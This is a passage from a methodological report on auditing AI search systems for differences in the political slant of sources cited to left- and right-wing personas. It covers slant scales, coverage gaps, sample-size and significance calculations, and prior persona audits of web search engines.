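| Crowd workers | Ratings by paid online workers | 358 | 0.49 |

The audience-based scales agree closely with one another, even across two social networks. They also agree well with reviewers' ratings, though clearly less closely, and less still with the public's ratings. This is partly because a scale with five or seven categories gives many outlets the same rating and so cannot match the order of a continuous score. It is also because the audience-based scales measure an outlet's audience rather than its content.

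These correlations probably overstate how well the scales agree on a typical set of AI citations. They cover outlets from one political extreme to the other, and any sensible scale would place Daily Kos to the left of Breitbart. AI search systems tend to cite mainstream outlets, which lie closer together, so small disagreements are more likely to change their order.

### Audience, article and zero

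Robertson and colleagues point out that people may share an article on social media in order to denounce it, which pulls the outlet's score towards its critics. Geography also affects scores. In DomainDemo, news9.com, a local news site in Oklahoma City, scores +0.30, and wickedlocal.com, which covers towns around Boston, scores −0.39. CNN, at −0.13, is closer to zero than either. This may be because Oklahomans share Oklahoma news and many of them are Republicans, which is a simpler explanation than a strong slant at both local sites. If one persona receives more local links than the other, their audience scores may therefore differ politically even when the articles do not.

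Even an accurate score for an outlet may be wrong for the page that the system cited. The Icelandic study, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, gives the example of Vísir, a mainstream portal that 61% of the public regard as politically independent. Expert reviewers flagged citations of Vísir eight times, sometimes as untrustworthy and sometimes as irrelevant. Every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A single score for Vísir cannot distinguish these pieces from the newsroom's own reporting. AllSides rates the news and opinion pages of some large newspapers separately, but an auditor who records only the domain of each citation cannot use those separate ratings.

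Zero also means different things on different scales. On the Twitter-based scales, it means equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared the website. On the Media Bias Monitor, it means the audience's liberals and conservatives balance out. On the AllSides scale, it means the company judges the outlet to be in the centre. Yang and colleagues warn that their zero may not be politically neutral. Democrats in their data shared an average of 74.9 different websites and Republicans 54.5, which would tend to push the typical website's score below zero whatever its content.

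This is a serious problem for baseline slant and a small one for the persona gap. If a scale places every outlet 0.1 too far left, the baseline is also 0.1 too far left, but the gap does not change because both personas' averages move by the same amount. Stretching a scale does change the gap, so it helps to state the gap as a distance between familiar outlets, as Robertson and colleagues do. On their scale, the New York Times and the Washington Post are 0.03 apart, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.13 apart.

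### One answer on two scales

Suppose an answer about immigration and wages cites five news websites once each. The audience scores below come from the 2018 Twitter-based table. The labels are AllSides' ratings of the outlets' news coverage as of 2024.

| Cited website | Audience score | AllSides label | Label as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | −0.26 | Lean left | −0.5 |
| Washington Post | −0.23 | Lean left | −0.5 |
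| HuffPost | −0.24 | Left | −1 |
| Wall Street Journal | +0.01 | Centre | 0 |
| Fox News | +0.61 | Right | +1 |
| **Slant of the answer** | **−0.02** | | **−0.20** |

The answer looks balanced on the audience scale but left-leaning on the editorial scale. HuffPost accounts for much of the disagreement. Its audience score is almost the same as that of the New York Times, but AllSides places it a full category further left.

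Suppose this was the left-wing persona's answer, and the right-wing persona's answer differs only in citing a second New York Times article instead of HuffPost. On the editorial scale, the right-wing persona's slant is −0.10 and the persona gap is +0.10. On the audience scale, the gap is −0.004, which is practically zero and has the opposite sign. If the system regularly made this substitution, an auditor with only the audience table would miss it.

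Sorting outlets into left, centre and right can make the disagreement worse. Yang counted DomainDemo scores between −0.33 and +0.33 as centre. The same cut-offs, applied to the audience scores above, would put four of the five outlets in the centre and none on the left, while AllSides puts three on the left. An auditor reporting the percentage of left-leaning citations would get 0% or 60% for the same answer, depending on which ratings they used.

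The lookup can fail without producing an error. The 2018 table lists HuffPost under its old address, huffingtonpost.com, so a program that searches for huffpost.com may record the outlet as unrated. Yang and Colavizza had a similar problem with the Media Bias Monitor, which returned several entries for the New York Times but no exact match. In such cases they used the average of all the entries, after checking on 1,113 other websites that averages and exact matches had similar distributions. Checking the most-cited websites by hand takes an hour or two and catches the errors that affect the results most.

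### Links without a score

Coverage, the share of citations whose website has a score on the chosen scale, is often low. In the data Yang analysed, 9% of citations went to news outlets. Of these, 98.6% had a slant score but only 80.8% had a reliability rating, so his slant results describe about 9% of all citations and his reliability results about 7%. Yang and Colavizza could score 16.6% of Wikipedia's 29.3 million citations for slant, and only 10.4% for both slant and reliability. Coverage also falls as a scale ages. DomainDemo's data end in April 2022, so outlets founded since then have no score.

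The unrated remainder is mostly pages that editorial raters do not review, such as government statistics, academic papers, Wikipedia articles, campaign websites and aggregators. Audience tables cover more kinds of websites. The 2018 table includes Donald Trump's campaign website, at +0.69, and DomainDemo includes government websites and online shops. But a score for a government website is hard to interpret. DomainDemo's 11 years of data span the Obama, Trump and Biden presidencies, so a single score for whitehouse.gov would average over all three.

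Low coverage would matter less if it were the same for every persona, but a system could cite different types of sources depending on the user's politics. Suppose each persona's answer has five links. The left-wing persona receives four newspaper articles from outlets that score −0.4 and one page of government statistics. The right-wing persona receives one such article and four government pages.

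| Treatment of unrated links | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Set to zero | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Analysed separately: share of links with a score | 80% | 20% | −60 points |

Dropping the unrated links yields a persona gap of zero, although the two users received very different evidence. Scoring the unrated links as zero gives a gap of +0.24, which a reader would take to mean that the right-wing persona received more right-leaning sources, when in fact it received none. Only the separate analysis shows what happened. Dropping unrated links is still the right way to calculate slant, provided the auditor reports each persona's coverage next to it.

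A worst-case calculation shows how much the unrated links could matter. If each unrated page could score anywhere from −1 to +1, the left-wing persona's true slant in this example would be between −0.52 and −0.12, and the right-wing persona's between −0.88 and +0.72. The gap could then be anything from −0.76 to +1.24. Government wage tables are very unlikely to be that partisan, but the wide range shows how little one scored link in five can establish. If 95% of each persona's links were rated, the same calculation would give a useful range.

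Sorting all the links by type gives a better description. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* uses seven types: fact-checking, news, government, Wikipedia, educational, research and other. It identifies news outlets from a list of more than 23,000 organizations and most other types from patterns in the address, such as ".gov" or ".edu". An auditor can then compare the share of each type between personas, as with slant scores. However, this scheme puts think tanks under research, along with international organizations. If a system cited the conservative Heritage Foundation to one persona and the liberal Center for American Progress to the other, the auditor would find no difference in types, and none in slant if they scored only news outlets. Think tanks should have their own category and, for policy questions, scores assigned by hand.

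### When the address hides the publisher

Yahoo and MSN republish articles from many other outlets on their own domains. If a system cites a Fox News report on Yahoo, a lookup by domain returns Yahoo's score or no score. A system could send one persona to National Review articles on Yahoo and the other to HuffPost articles on Yahoo, and an audit that compares domains would find no difference.

Scoring by domain can also wrongly give identical articles different scores. Hundreds of local websites may carry the same Associated Press report word for word. On DomainDemo's scale, the report would score +0.30 on news9.com and −0.39 on wickedlocal.com.

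An auditor can handle republished articles by recording two publishers for each link, the one that hosts the page and the one that wrote the article. The original publisher is usually credited near the headline, and some pages also include the original address in their code. The auditor can then calculate slant separately for each publisher. The original publisher's score is the better guide to the content, but the host's score may matter more if the study is about which brands readers see. Republished pages that give no credit belong with the unrated links. Checking every citation is tedious, but a few portals usually account for most of the republished articles.

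### Scores for other countries

All the Twitter-based scores above come from Americans. The tables may include the BBC or the Guardian, but those scores reflect the Americans who share them, and these Americans are unlikely to resemble British readers. Smaller foreign outlets will often be missing.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* scores Icelandic outlets by their audiences, using a nationally representative survey that the country's Media Commission conducted in 2024. For each outlet, the researchers subtracted the percentage of readers on the left from the percentage on the right, then compared the result with the same figure for the whole population. If 40% of an outlet's readers were on the right and 25% on the left, its raw skew would be +0.15. If the population figure were zero, the outlet would lean right by 0.15. A score of zero means that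 the outlet's audience has the same left-right balance as the country, which is easier to explain than a zero based on a social network's users.

The survey covered 11 outlets. The system, a public information service about the European Union, cited nine of them in its 287 web-search answers, for a total of 153 scored references. The 187 answers that experts reviewed cited an average of 5.8 sources each. If the other answers were similar, the scores cover only about 9% of all references. Among the scored references, the cited outlets leaned right, with a skew of +0.17, and 57% of the references went to outlets with right-leaning audiences.

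The researchers scored each outlet on a second scale, from nationalist to internationalist, because the questions concerned a referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. The average cited source matched the population on that scale. An auditor using only the left-right scale would have reported a political tilt on a dimension that was not the main one in the vote. Where parties do not divide neatly into left and right, auditors may want to ask first which division the persona is supposed to represent.

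The skew fell from +0.17 to −0.01 when the researchers ran the same questions through the same model a few days later, asking for citations in a structured list instead of free text. The system cited the public broadcaster RÚV 50 times, having never cited it before. The outlets' scores were the same both times, so the change came from the citations. With only 11 outlets on the scale, a shift towards or away from one or two of them can move the average noticeably. The survey also had few readers of the smallest outlets, so the scores for those outlets are uncertain.

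Researchers could use the method in any other country where a survey covers both media use and political views. This takes far more work than downloading an American table, but without it, an audit of German or Brazilian personas is unlikely to measure the right thing.

### Choosing the scales

A sound default is to score slant on two scales, one based on audiences and one on editorial judgement, and to name both before collecting any data. A second audience-based scale would add little, because such scales agree closely with each other. For an American audit, DomainDemo and Media Bias/Fact Check are a practical pair because they have nearly 3,000 websites in common, while DomainDemo and AllSides share 189. Reliability should be scored on a separate scale and reported separately.

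Auditors should choose their scales and scoring rules in advance, because someone who tries seven tables, with and without cut-offs, can easily find one that shows a gap by chance. The written plan should state the version and date of each table, the numbers assigned to categories, the treatment of republished articles, the rule for unrated links, and which scale will be used for the main result.

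If both scales show a gap of similar size, the choice of scale is unlikely to explain it. If only the audience scale shows a gap, the two personas may be receiving outlets with different readers but similar content, most likely local news. A gap on the editorial scale alone suggests substitutions like the one between HuffPost and the New York Times. When only one scale shows a gap, the auditor should publish both figures and check which websites cause the difference.

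The same table should show coverage separately for each persona and each scale. If coverage is 60% for both personas, a gap of 0.10 describes most of the links. If coverage is 60% for one persona and 25% for the other, the same gap is mainly a sign that the system is giving the two users different kinds of sources, and the auditor should report the types of website first.

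## How many questions and repeated answers an audit needs

An audit that asks 24 questions seven times under each of two personas produces 336 answers. If every answer has five scored links, the spreadsheet has 1,680 rows. Treating each row as an independent data point would leave the persona gap unchanged but make its error bars much too small.

### Links come in clusters

Links in the same answer usually come from the same few searches. If one search happens to return mostly right-leaning pages, several links move to the right together. In the extreme case where all five links in an answer always have the same score, the 1,680 rows contain no more information than 336 would. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, would then be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In general, for m links per answer whose scores have a correlation of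 ρ,

true variance = naive variance × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five links per answer and a correlation of 0.24, the true standard error is 1.4 times the naive one, and the ratio grows as answers cite more sources. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search systems, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer. With that many links and the same correlation, the true standard error would be about twice the naive one.

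Answers to the same question also resemble one another. Running "Does immigration lower wages for American workers?" a hundred times shows precisely how the system treats that question, but not how it treats questions about vaccines. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how clusters of related questions affect tests of language models. Accounting for these clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages. Ten phrasings of the immigration question are like ten translations of one problem, so an auditor should count them as one question.

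Minici and colleagues had this problem when they compared the slant of three models with that of Google News. Their simplest test used more than 4,500 links as data points, but these came from 672 lists of results on only 24 topics. They recognized the weakness and also fitted a model that allows each topic its own baseline. This is an improvement, but it still treats links in the same list as independent. Their weakest result, a slight left tilt for Gemini 2.0 Flash (p = 0.03), is the most likely to lose significance with wider error bars.

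A few outlets also supply most of the links. In Yang's data, the 20 most-cited outlets accounted for 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. If the slant score for one of these outlets is wrong, the same error enters the data hundreds of times, and collecting more answers doesn't average it out. A simple check is to leave out each of the most-cited outlets in turn and recalculate the gap. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) computes its error bars by resampling whole web domains, because documents from one outlet are not independent. Resampling domains in a persona audit would show how much the result depends on particular outlets. The auditor would still need error bars based on questions, since she mainly wants to know what would happen on questions she did not ask.

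### Plain and rank-weighted averages

The formulas so far give every scored link in an answer equal weight. Audits of search engines often give more weight to links near the top of the page, where people click most. Robertson and colleagues first take the average score of the top result alone, then of the top two, then of the top three, and so on to the end of the list. The rank-weighted average is the mean of all these averages. For r scored links,

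average of the first i links: B(i) = (s₁ + … + sᵢ) / i

rank-weighted average = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r

Suppose an answer has three links that score +0.7, +0.5 and 0, in that order. The successive averages are +0.7, +0.6 and +0.4, and their mean is the rank-weighted average, +0.57. Reversing the order lowers it to +0.22, while the plain mean stays at +0.40. In a list of ten links, the top link has 29 times the weight of the bottom one.

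Rank weighting suits a page of search results because the search engine orders the results and readers start at the top. Robertson and colleagues used it for the results people saw on Google, but took a plain mean for the websites people visited, which had no ranking. The links in an AI answer are usually closer to the unranked case. They appear in the order of the sentences they support, so the first link may only support a definition. A link's position also means different things in different products, so *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recommends reporting rank-sensitive measures only as a supplement.

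Rank weighting also adds noise. If link scores are independent, a rank-weighted average of ten links is only about as precise as a plain mean of six. The top link may well also vary between answers to the same prompt. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time, though these were items such as products or board games rather than links. Hagar's rule of scoring only the first three cited articles is a cruder form of rank weighting.

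The plain mean is the better main measure for most persona audits. Rank weighting is a useful second measure when the product shows its sources as a list beside the answer.

### The variance of the persona gap

The persona gap measured in an audit differs from the true gap because the audit covers only some of the possible questions and because the system answers each one a little differently every time.

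Suppose there are Q questions and R answers to each question from each persona. Let T be the standard deviation of the true gap across questions. It is large if the system tailors its links on immigration but not on vaccines. Let S be the standard deviation of the slant of repeated answers to the same question from the same persona. For one question,

estimated gap = true gap + average noise for the right-wing persona − average noise for the left-wing persona

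The true gap varies from question to question with variance T². Averaging R answers reduces the noise variance for each persona from S² to S²/R. Because the two personas' noise is independent, the variances add up even though the formula subtracts one from the other. The estimated gap for one question therefore has a variance of T² + 2S²/R. The audit then averages over Q independent questions, which divides the variance by Q:

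variance of the persona gap = (T² + 2S²/R) / Q

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller derives the same formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two personas.

A question's baseline slant does not appear in the formula because it is the same for both personas and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one persona's result from the other's. This is the main statistical benefit of asking both personas identical questions.

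The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the audit would usually find. By the usual convention, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no gap. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time. For the audit to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

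minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

With few questions the multiplier is slightly higher, at about 2.9 for 24 questions.

### Dividing 336 answers between questions and repeats

Suppose, for illustration, that slant is scored from −1 to +1, T is 0.10 and S is 0.25. An auditor who can collect 336 answers has 168 for each persona, and could divide them between questions and repeated answers in several ways.

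| Questions | Repeats per persona | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 0.049 | 0.137 |
| 24 | 7 | 0.034 | 0.095 |
| 42 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 84 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 168 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.079 |

For 24 questions and seven repeats, the variance is (0.01 + 0.125/7) / 24 = 0.00116. Its square root is 0.034, and 2.8 times that is 0.095.

For a fixed total number of answers, using more questions and fewer repeats always lowers the variance, which is T²/Q + 2S²/(QR). The second term depends only on the total number of answers, so it stays the same, while the first shrinks with every new question. In this example the improvement from 24 questions to 168 is modest because T is small. If T were 0.30, because the system tailors its links heavily on some questions and not at all on others, the same increase would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 0.188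 to 0.100.

In the same example, treating links as independent observations makes the standard error too small. Suppose individual links vary around the average for their question and persona with a standard deviation of 0.40. Treating the 1,680 links from 24 questions as independent then gives a standard error of 0.020 instead of 0.034. An estimated gap of 0.05 would look significant (p = 0.01), although the correct p-value is about 0.15.

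There are still good reasons to repeat some questions. Without repeats, an auditor can calculate the standard error of the overall gap from the spread of the question gaps, but she cannot tell how much of that spread is noise or say much about any single question. Using two repeats of 84 questions loses almost no precision and lets her estimate the noise. Good neutral questions also take time to write, so repeating an existing one may be less work than adding another.

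Guidance on monitoring brands in AI search often recommends seven or eight repeats per prompt. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this field, cautions that the number comes from a small set of Swiss queries with at most ten repeats each. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), the source of the number, draws smaller samples from those ten runs to estimate how quickly error shrinks with more repeats. Any two samples of eight out of ten share at least six runs, so they agree more than two fresh samples would. By the standard correction for this overlap, the estimated error at eight runs would be less than half the real error. *Don't Measure Once* notes the same problem for samples of nine.

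Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that the number of runs needed depends on the task. Eight runs almost always identified the item an engine most often named first if that item led by at least 40 percentage points, but only about half the time if it led by 10 or fewer. A persona audit is a different task because it needs an accurate average over many questions, not a reliable answer for each.

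The survey recommends repeating questions until the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. This is sensible if the auditor sets the target width in advance. Stopping as soon as the gap becomes statistically significant would raise the false positive rate far above 5%.

### Replacing the assumed figures

An auditor should look for published values of T and S before choosing a design. The most useful values would come from the system and slant scale the audit will use, with repeated answers to each question. Such values are hard to find for citation slant, and the closest substitutes measure something else.

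The closest study is probably Selvam and Ghosh's *CITECHOICE* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 search the web for everyday queries, froze the searches and pages, and changed only how one page was laid out or ordered before the model wrote its answer again. When they regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, the model reversed its decision on whether to cite the page 15% of the time. They attribute 45% of the variation in single-run effects to this kind of noise. Under the assumptions above, noise accounts for 93% of the variance in a single-run question gap.

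If total variance stayed the same but noise made up only 45% of it, T would be 0.27 and S would be 0.17. The design with 168 questions could still detect a gap of 0.079, but the one with 24 questions could detect only gaps of 0.165 or more. This considerably strengthens the case for more questions. But the 45% figure may be too low for a live audit, because frozen searches remove any noise from retrieval. It also applies to citations of particular pages, not to the pages' politics.

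A pilot is more reliable than borrowed figures. Asking 20 questions five times for each of the two personas would take 200 answers. The variance among the five repeats, averaged over all questions and both personas, estimates S². The variance of the 20 question gaps, minus 2S²/5, estimates T². If the estimate of T² is negative, the pilot gives no sign that the gap differs between questions, though 20 questions are too few to rule out such differences. Low coverage will raise S, because each answer then has fewer scored links to average.

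The pilot should use questions like those in the full audit. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in answer stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves produced more stable answers than prompts from existing collections, so a pilot with tidy, invented questions may underestimate how much answers vary.

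Each repeated answer must also be newly generated. *Scoring With the Engine* reports an exact duplicate of one day's results in the next day's data. If a system serves a stored copy of an earlier answer, seven rows may contain only one observation. The auditor should check the log for identical answers.

### Tests that respect the design

The simplest sound analysis is a paired test. The auditor calculates one gap per question, averages the gaps, and divides the mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question gaps divided by √Q. The auditor doesn't need to know T and S separately, because the spread of the question gaps already includes both.

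An unpaired test compares the average for all right-wing answers with the average for all left-wing answers, so it loses the precision gained by asking both personas the same questions. If baseline slant varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.30, giving each persona its own 168 questions would raise the standard error from 0.028 to about 0.043. Sometimes only an unpaired test is possible. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) subtracts left from right within each pair for queries that came in matched versions, but it can only compare the two groups' averages for queries from real Reddit users, who did not write in pairs.

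A mixed-effects model does the same job as the paired test when the data are less tidy, for instance when some questions have seven answers and others have four. With persona coded as −½ for left and +½ for right, it takes the form

slant of an answer = average + question's baseline + (average gap + question's deviation from that gap) × persona + noise

The question's baseline and its deviation are random effects, so the model treats the questions as a sample from a larger set. Many analysts include only the baseline, which assumes the gap is the same for every question and makes the error bars too small when it varies. With 24 questions and seven repeats, a baseline-only model would give a standard error of about 0.028 instead of the correct 0.034. If T were 0.30, it would give 0.032 instead of 0.067.

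A question-level bootstrap makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. The auditor draws 24 questions at random from the 24 in the audit, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each time she draws a question, she includes all of its answers. She recalculates the gap, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues resampled prompts this way 2,000 times. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions, where the ordinary formula works well, but it is convenient for rank-weighted averages and other complicated measures.

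Whatever the method, the interval should be for the gap itself. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) gives an example from 200 queries about running gear, in which Tom's Guide received 9.5% of citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). Estimates can be this imprecise even with 200 answers. The two intervals overlap, but that does not establish that the difference is insignificant. In a persona audit, comparing separate intervals would also ignore the pairing of answers across personas.

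A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If politics made no difference, the labels "left" and "right" would be arbitrary, and swapping them on any question would only reverse the sign of its gap. The auditor swaps the labels on about half the questions, chosen at random, recalculates the average gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. Shuffling labels among individual links would repeat the original mistake, because it breaks up the clusters.

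With only five questions, the permutation test cannot reach the 5% level, even if all five gaps are large and positive. Five questions allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Hagar's case study used five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. An auditor can use repeated answers to test for a gap on those five questions, by swapping labels among the answers to each question, but the result would not establish that a similar gap exists across political questions in general.

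### Many models, topics and scales

An audit of six models on five topics, scored on two scales, produces 60 persona gaps. If no model tailored its links, about three of the 60 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. An auditor who published only those three would appear to have found tailoring.

If the auditor names one main result in the written plan, such as the gap averaged over all models and topics on one scale, that result needs no correction for multiple testing, but the other tests do. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Selvam and Ghosh declared one main test and corrected 16 others this way. One p-value rose from 0.0022 to 0.033 and remained significant. Another rose from 0.035 to 0.350, and that effect was zero when they repeated the experiment on new pairs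 of pages.

Holm's method is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are when two scales score the same answers. A permutation test can account for this correlation. The auditor randomly swaps the labels on some questions, making the same swaps in every model and on both scales, then divides each resulting gap by its standard error and records the largest value. After many repetitions, an observed gap counts as significant if, divided by its own standard error, it exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

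Comparing two models requires a test of the difference between their gaps. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.10 and another a gap of 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.034. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.048 if the two estimates are independent. That difference is not significant, so it doesn't show that the first model tailors its links more.

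### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant gap is weak evidence that there is no gap. With 24 questions and seven repeats, the example audit would miss a true gap of 0.05 about seven times in ten. In their main test, Selvam and Ghosh found that a more structured layout raised a page's chance of being cited by 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +10.4. Their study could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more, so they rightly call the result "unresolved rather than evidence of zero." The same caution applies to Minici and colleagues, who found no significant change when they told the models about the user's traits.

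To show that a gap is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. She first fixes a margin, the largest gap she would regard as unimportant. The test starts by assuming that the true gap is outside this margin, whereas a standard test starts by assuming that there is no gap. She then calculates a 90% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors, and concludes that the gap is negligible only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

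An estimated gap of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.034 has an interval from −0.04 to +0.08. The gap is not significant, but the auditor can't report that it is small, because the interval extends past the 0.05 margin for a negligible gap. With a standard error of 0.017, the interval would run from −0.01 to +0.048, and the auditor could report that any average gap is probably below 0.05. A gap can also be both significant and negligible. For example, an estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 is clearly above zero and clearly below 0.05.

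The auditor must judge what margin matters before seeing the data, since almost any result is "negligible" with a wide enough margin. Real behaviour can serve as a reference point. Robertson and colleagues found that the news results strong Republicans and strong Democrats chose to click on Google differed in slant by an average of 0.106 in 2018 and 0.096 in 2020. A margin of 0.05 on that scale would be about half that difference. A different slant scale would need a different margin. The auditor should also report T, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

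Equivalence tests need large audits. With 24 questions and seven repeats, the 90% interval extends 0.056 on either side of the estimate, so the audit could not show that the gap is below 0.05 even if the estimate were zero. Under the same assumptions, an audit with one answer per persona would need about 460 questions, or roughly 930 answers for each model, to have an 80% chance of showing this if the true gap were zero.

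## What persona tests of search engines found

Researchers have tested search engines with simulated users since 2012. Their results cover Google, Bing and a few smaller engines up to 2024, so they provide background but no direct evidence about AI search. In most of these tests, a user's politics alone hardly changed the slant of the links. Location and the wording of the search sometimes mattered more, and the widest political differences came from what people chose to click and read.

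### Simulated users

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) extended a 2013 paper that set the pattern for later audits. The researchers paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches each through the researchers' own server. Whenever a participant searched, two new accounts with almost no history ran the same search at the same time. The researchers measured noise by comparing the two new accounts' results. After subtracting that noise, they attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalization.

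To find which traits affected search results, the researchers created accounts that differed in one trait at a time and ran the same 120 searches from each, every day for 30 days. Location changed about one result per search, and logging in also changed the results. Age, gender and browser had no measurable effect.

None of these accounts had a political identity. The closest were ten accounts on each engine that each favoured one news site. One ran news searches 24 times a day and clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared in the top ten. After 30 days, the favoured sites ranked about the same as they did for an account that clicked on nothing. This is a clear null result for the rank of a single site, but not for the slant of the whole page.

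Hannák and colleagues found one effect of past behaviour, which they call carry-over. Someone who searched Google for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, saw results for the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches.

Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, gave their simulated users political leanings and much longer histories. They ran 150 automated browsers in 25 American cities, with two Democrats, two Republicans and two non-partisans in each. From October 2020 to February 2021, every partisan browser visited three to five partisan websites a day and ran three to nine partisan searches, such as "clean energy" for a Democrat. None logged in to a Google account. Each day, all the browsers also ran the same Google searches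 about the election, taken from terms trending at the time.

Republican and Democratic personas got results with practically the same political slant, even though the average pair of users shared only about six of eight results. On a scale from −1 to +1, the Republicans' results were 0.0004 to the right of the Democrats' (p = 0.72). The published test statistic implies a 90% interval from about −0.001 to +0.002, so this gap would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. Matter and colleagues counted missing ratings as zero, which shrinks differences, but the gap would still be well inside the margin if it were ten times larger.

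Search results depended more on the city than on the user. Browsers in Republican cities received results 0.010 to the right of those in Democratic cities (p = 0.04), mainly because Google showed them local websites. This difference is smaller than the 0.03 between the New York Times and the Washington Post on the Twitter-based scale. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* found no notable difference among 15 American counties before the 2024 election, but it counted how often results mentioned each party and did not score the sources.

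Google did respond to browsing history in one respect, placing the highest-ranked of a user's favourite websites about one position higher for every 75 visits the user had made to those sites. This created no persona gap because the sites that benefited were mostly popular and fairly centrist. The personas were also unevenly matched. The sites most typical of Republicans, such as WND and the Daily Caller, are much less popular than those most typical of Democrats, such as CNN and the New York Times, and so are less likely to reach Google's first page. The study is therefore weaker evidence about a conservative who reads Fox News every day.

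Findings on Google News conflict. Damião and colleagues cite *Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search* (Le, Maragh and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that a user's political leaning can affect the slant of results, especially in news listings. But in a Live Science article, *Google News Searches Aren't Politically Biased, but They Do Like Mainstream Media*, researchers describe finding little personalization. In their data, 49% of recommendations went to the New York Times, CNN, Politico, the Washington Post and HuffPost, which is a sign of baseline slant rather than a persona gap.

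Damião and colleagues ran their own audit of Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the spring of 2024. Their browsers connected from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, and sent 27 searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict and 27 unrelated ones, such as "how to tie a tie". Results varied more for searches about the conflict than for the others, particularly between locations. Browsing history, which they tested with ten searches, also changed the results on Google and DuckDuckGo, although neither company lists it among the factors that affect results. Yahoo, which says it uses browsing history, showed the smallest differences.

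These histories differed by subject, not political side. The audit is good evidence that what a user has read can affect the ranking, but it cannot show whether a pro-Israel reader receives more pro-Israel links.

### Real users

A simulated history only roughly approximates a real one. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) surveyed 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and used a browser extension to collect Google results on the participants' computers. The study also produced the Twitter-based slant scores of 2018. Matter and colleagues count it among the studies that found weaker personalization than their own.

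A larger project by Robertson and colleagues, published in Nature in 2023, compared the results people saw on Google with the results they followed and the websites they visited by any route. According to the 2022 preprint, a browser extension saved the result pages that appeared on participants' screens in two election years, collecting 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. Other logs recorded the followed results and website visits for up to 333 people in 2018 and 688 in 2020.

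| Slant of news, strong Republicans minus strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both years, the gap in what Google showed was less than a third of the gap in what people read overall. Similarly, strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats did, but Google did not show them more of it.

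The participants in the first row typed their own searches and differed in age, location and much else, so the figures are not persona gaps. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for the words in the searches. After the same adjustment, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning links than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020.

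This is the most realistic evidence available on conventional search, and it suggests that the gap comes mainly from users' own choices. However, the study covered only desktop computers, and its participants had agreed to install tracking software, which many people would refuse.

### Partisan wording

Liberals and conservatives may also type different words, which can change the results by itself. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) isolated this effect in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*. They asked people in California, Ohio and Texas which terms they would use to look up a Senate candidate, and kept the answers of 1,045 liberals and conservatives. After balancing the groups, they ran the remaining 1,878 distinct searches the day before the election. They used a browser with no history or login, so the user's identity could not affect the results.

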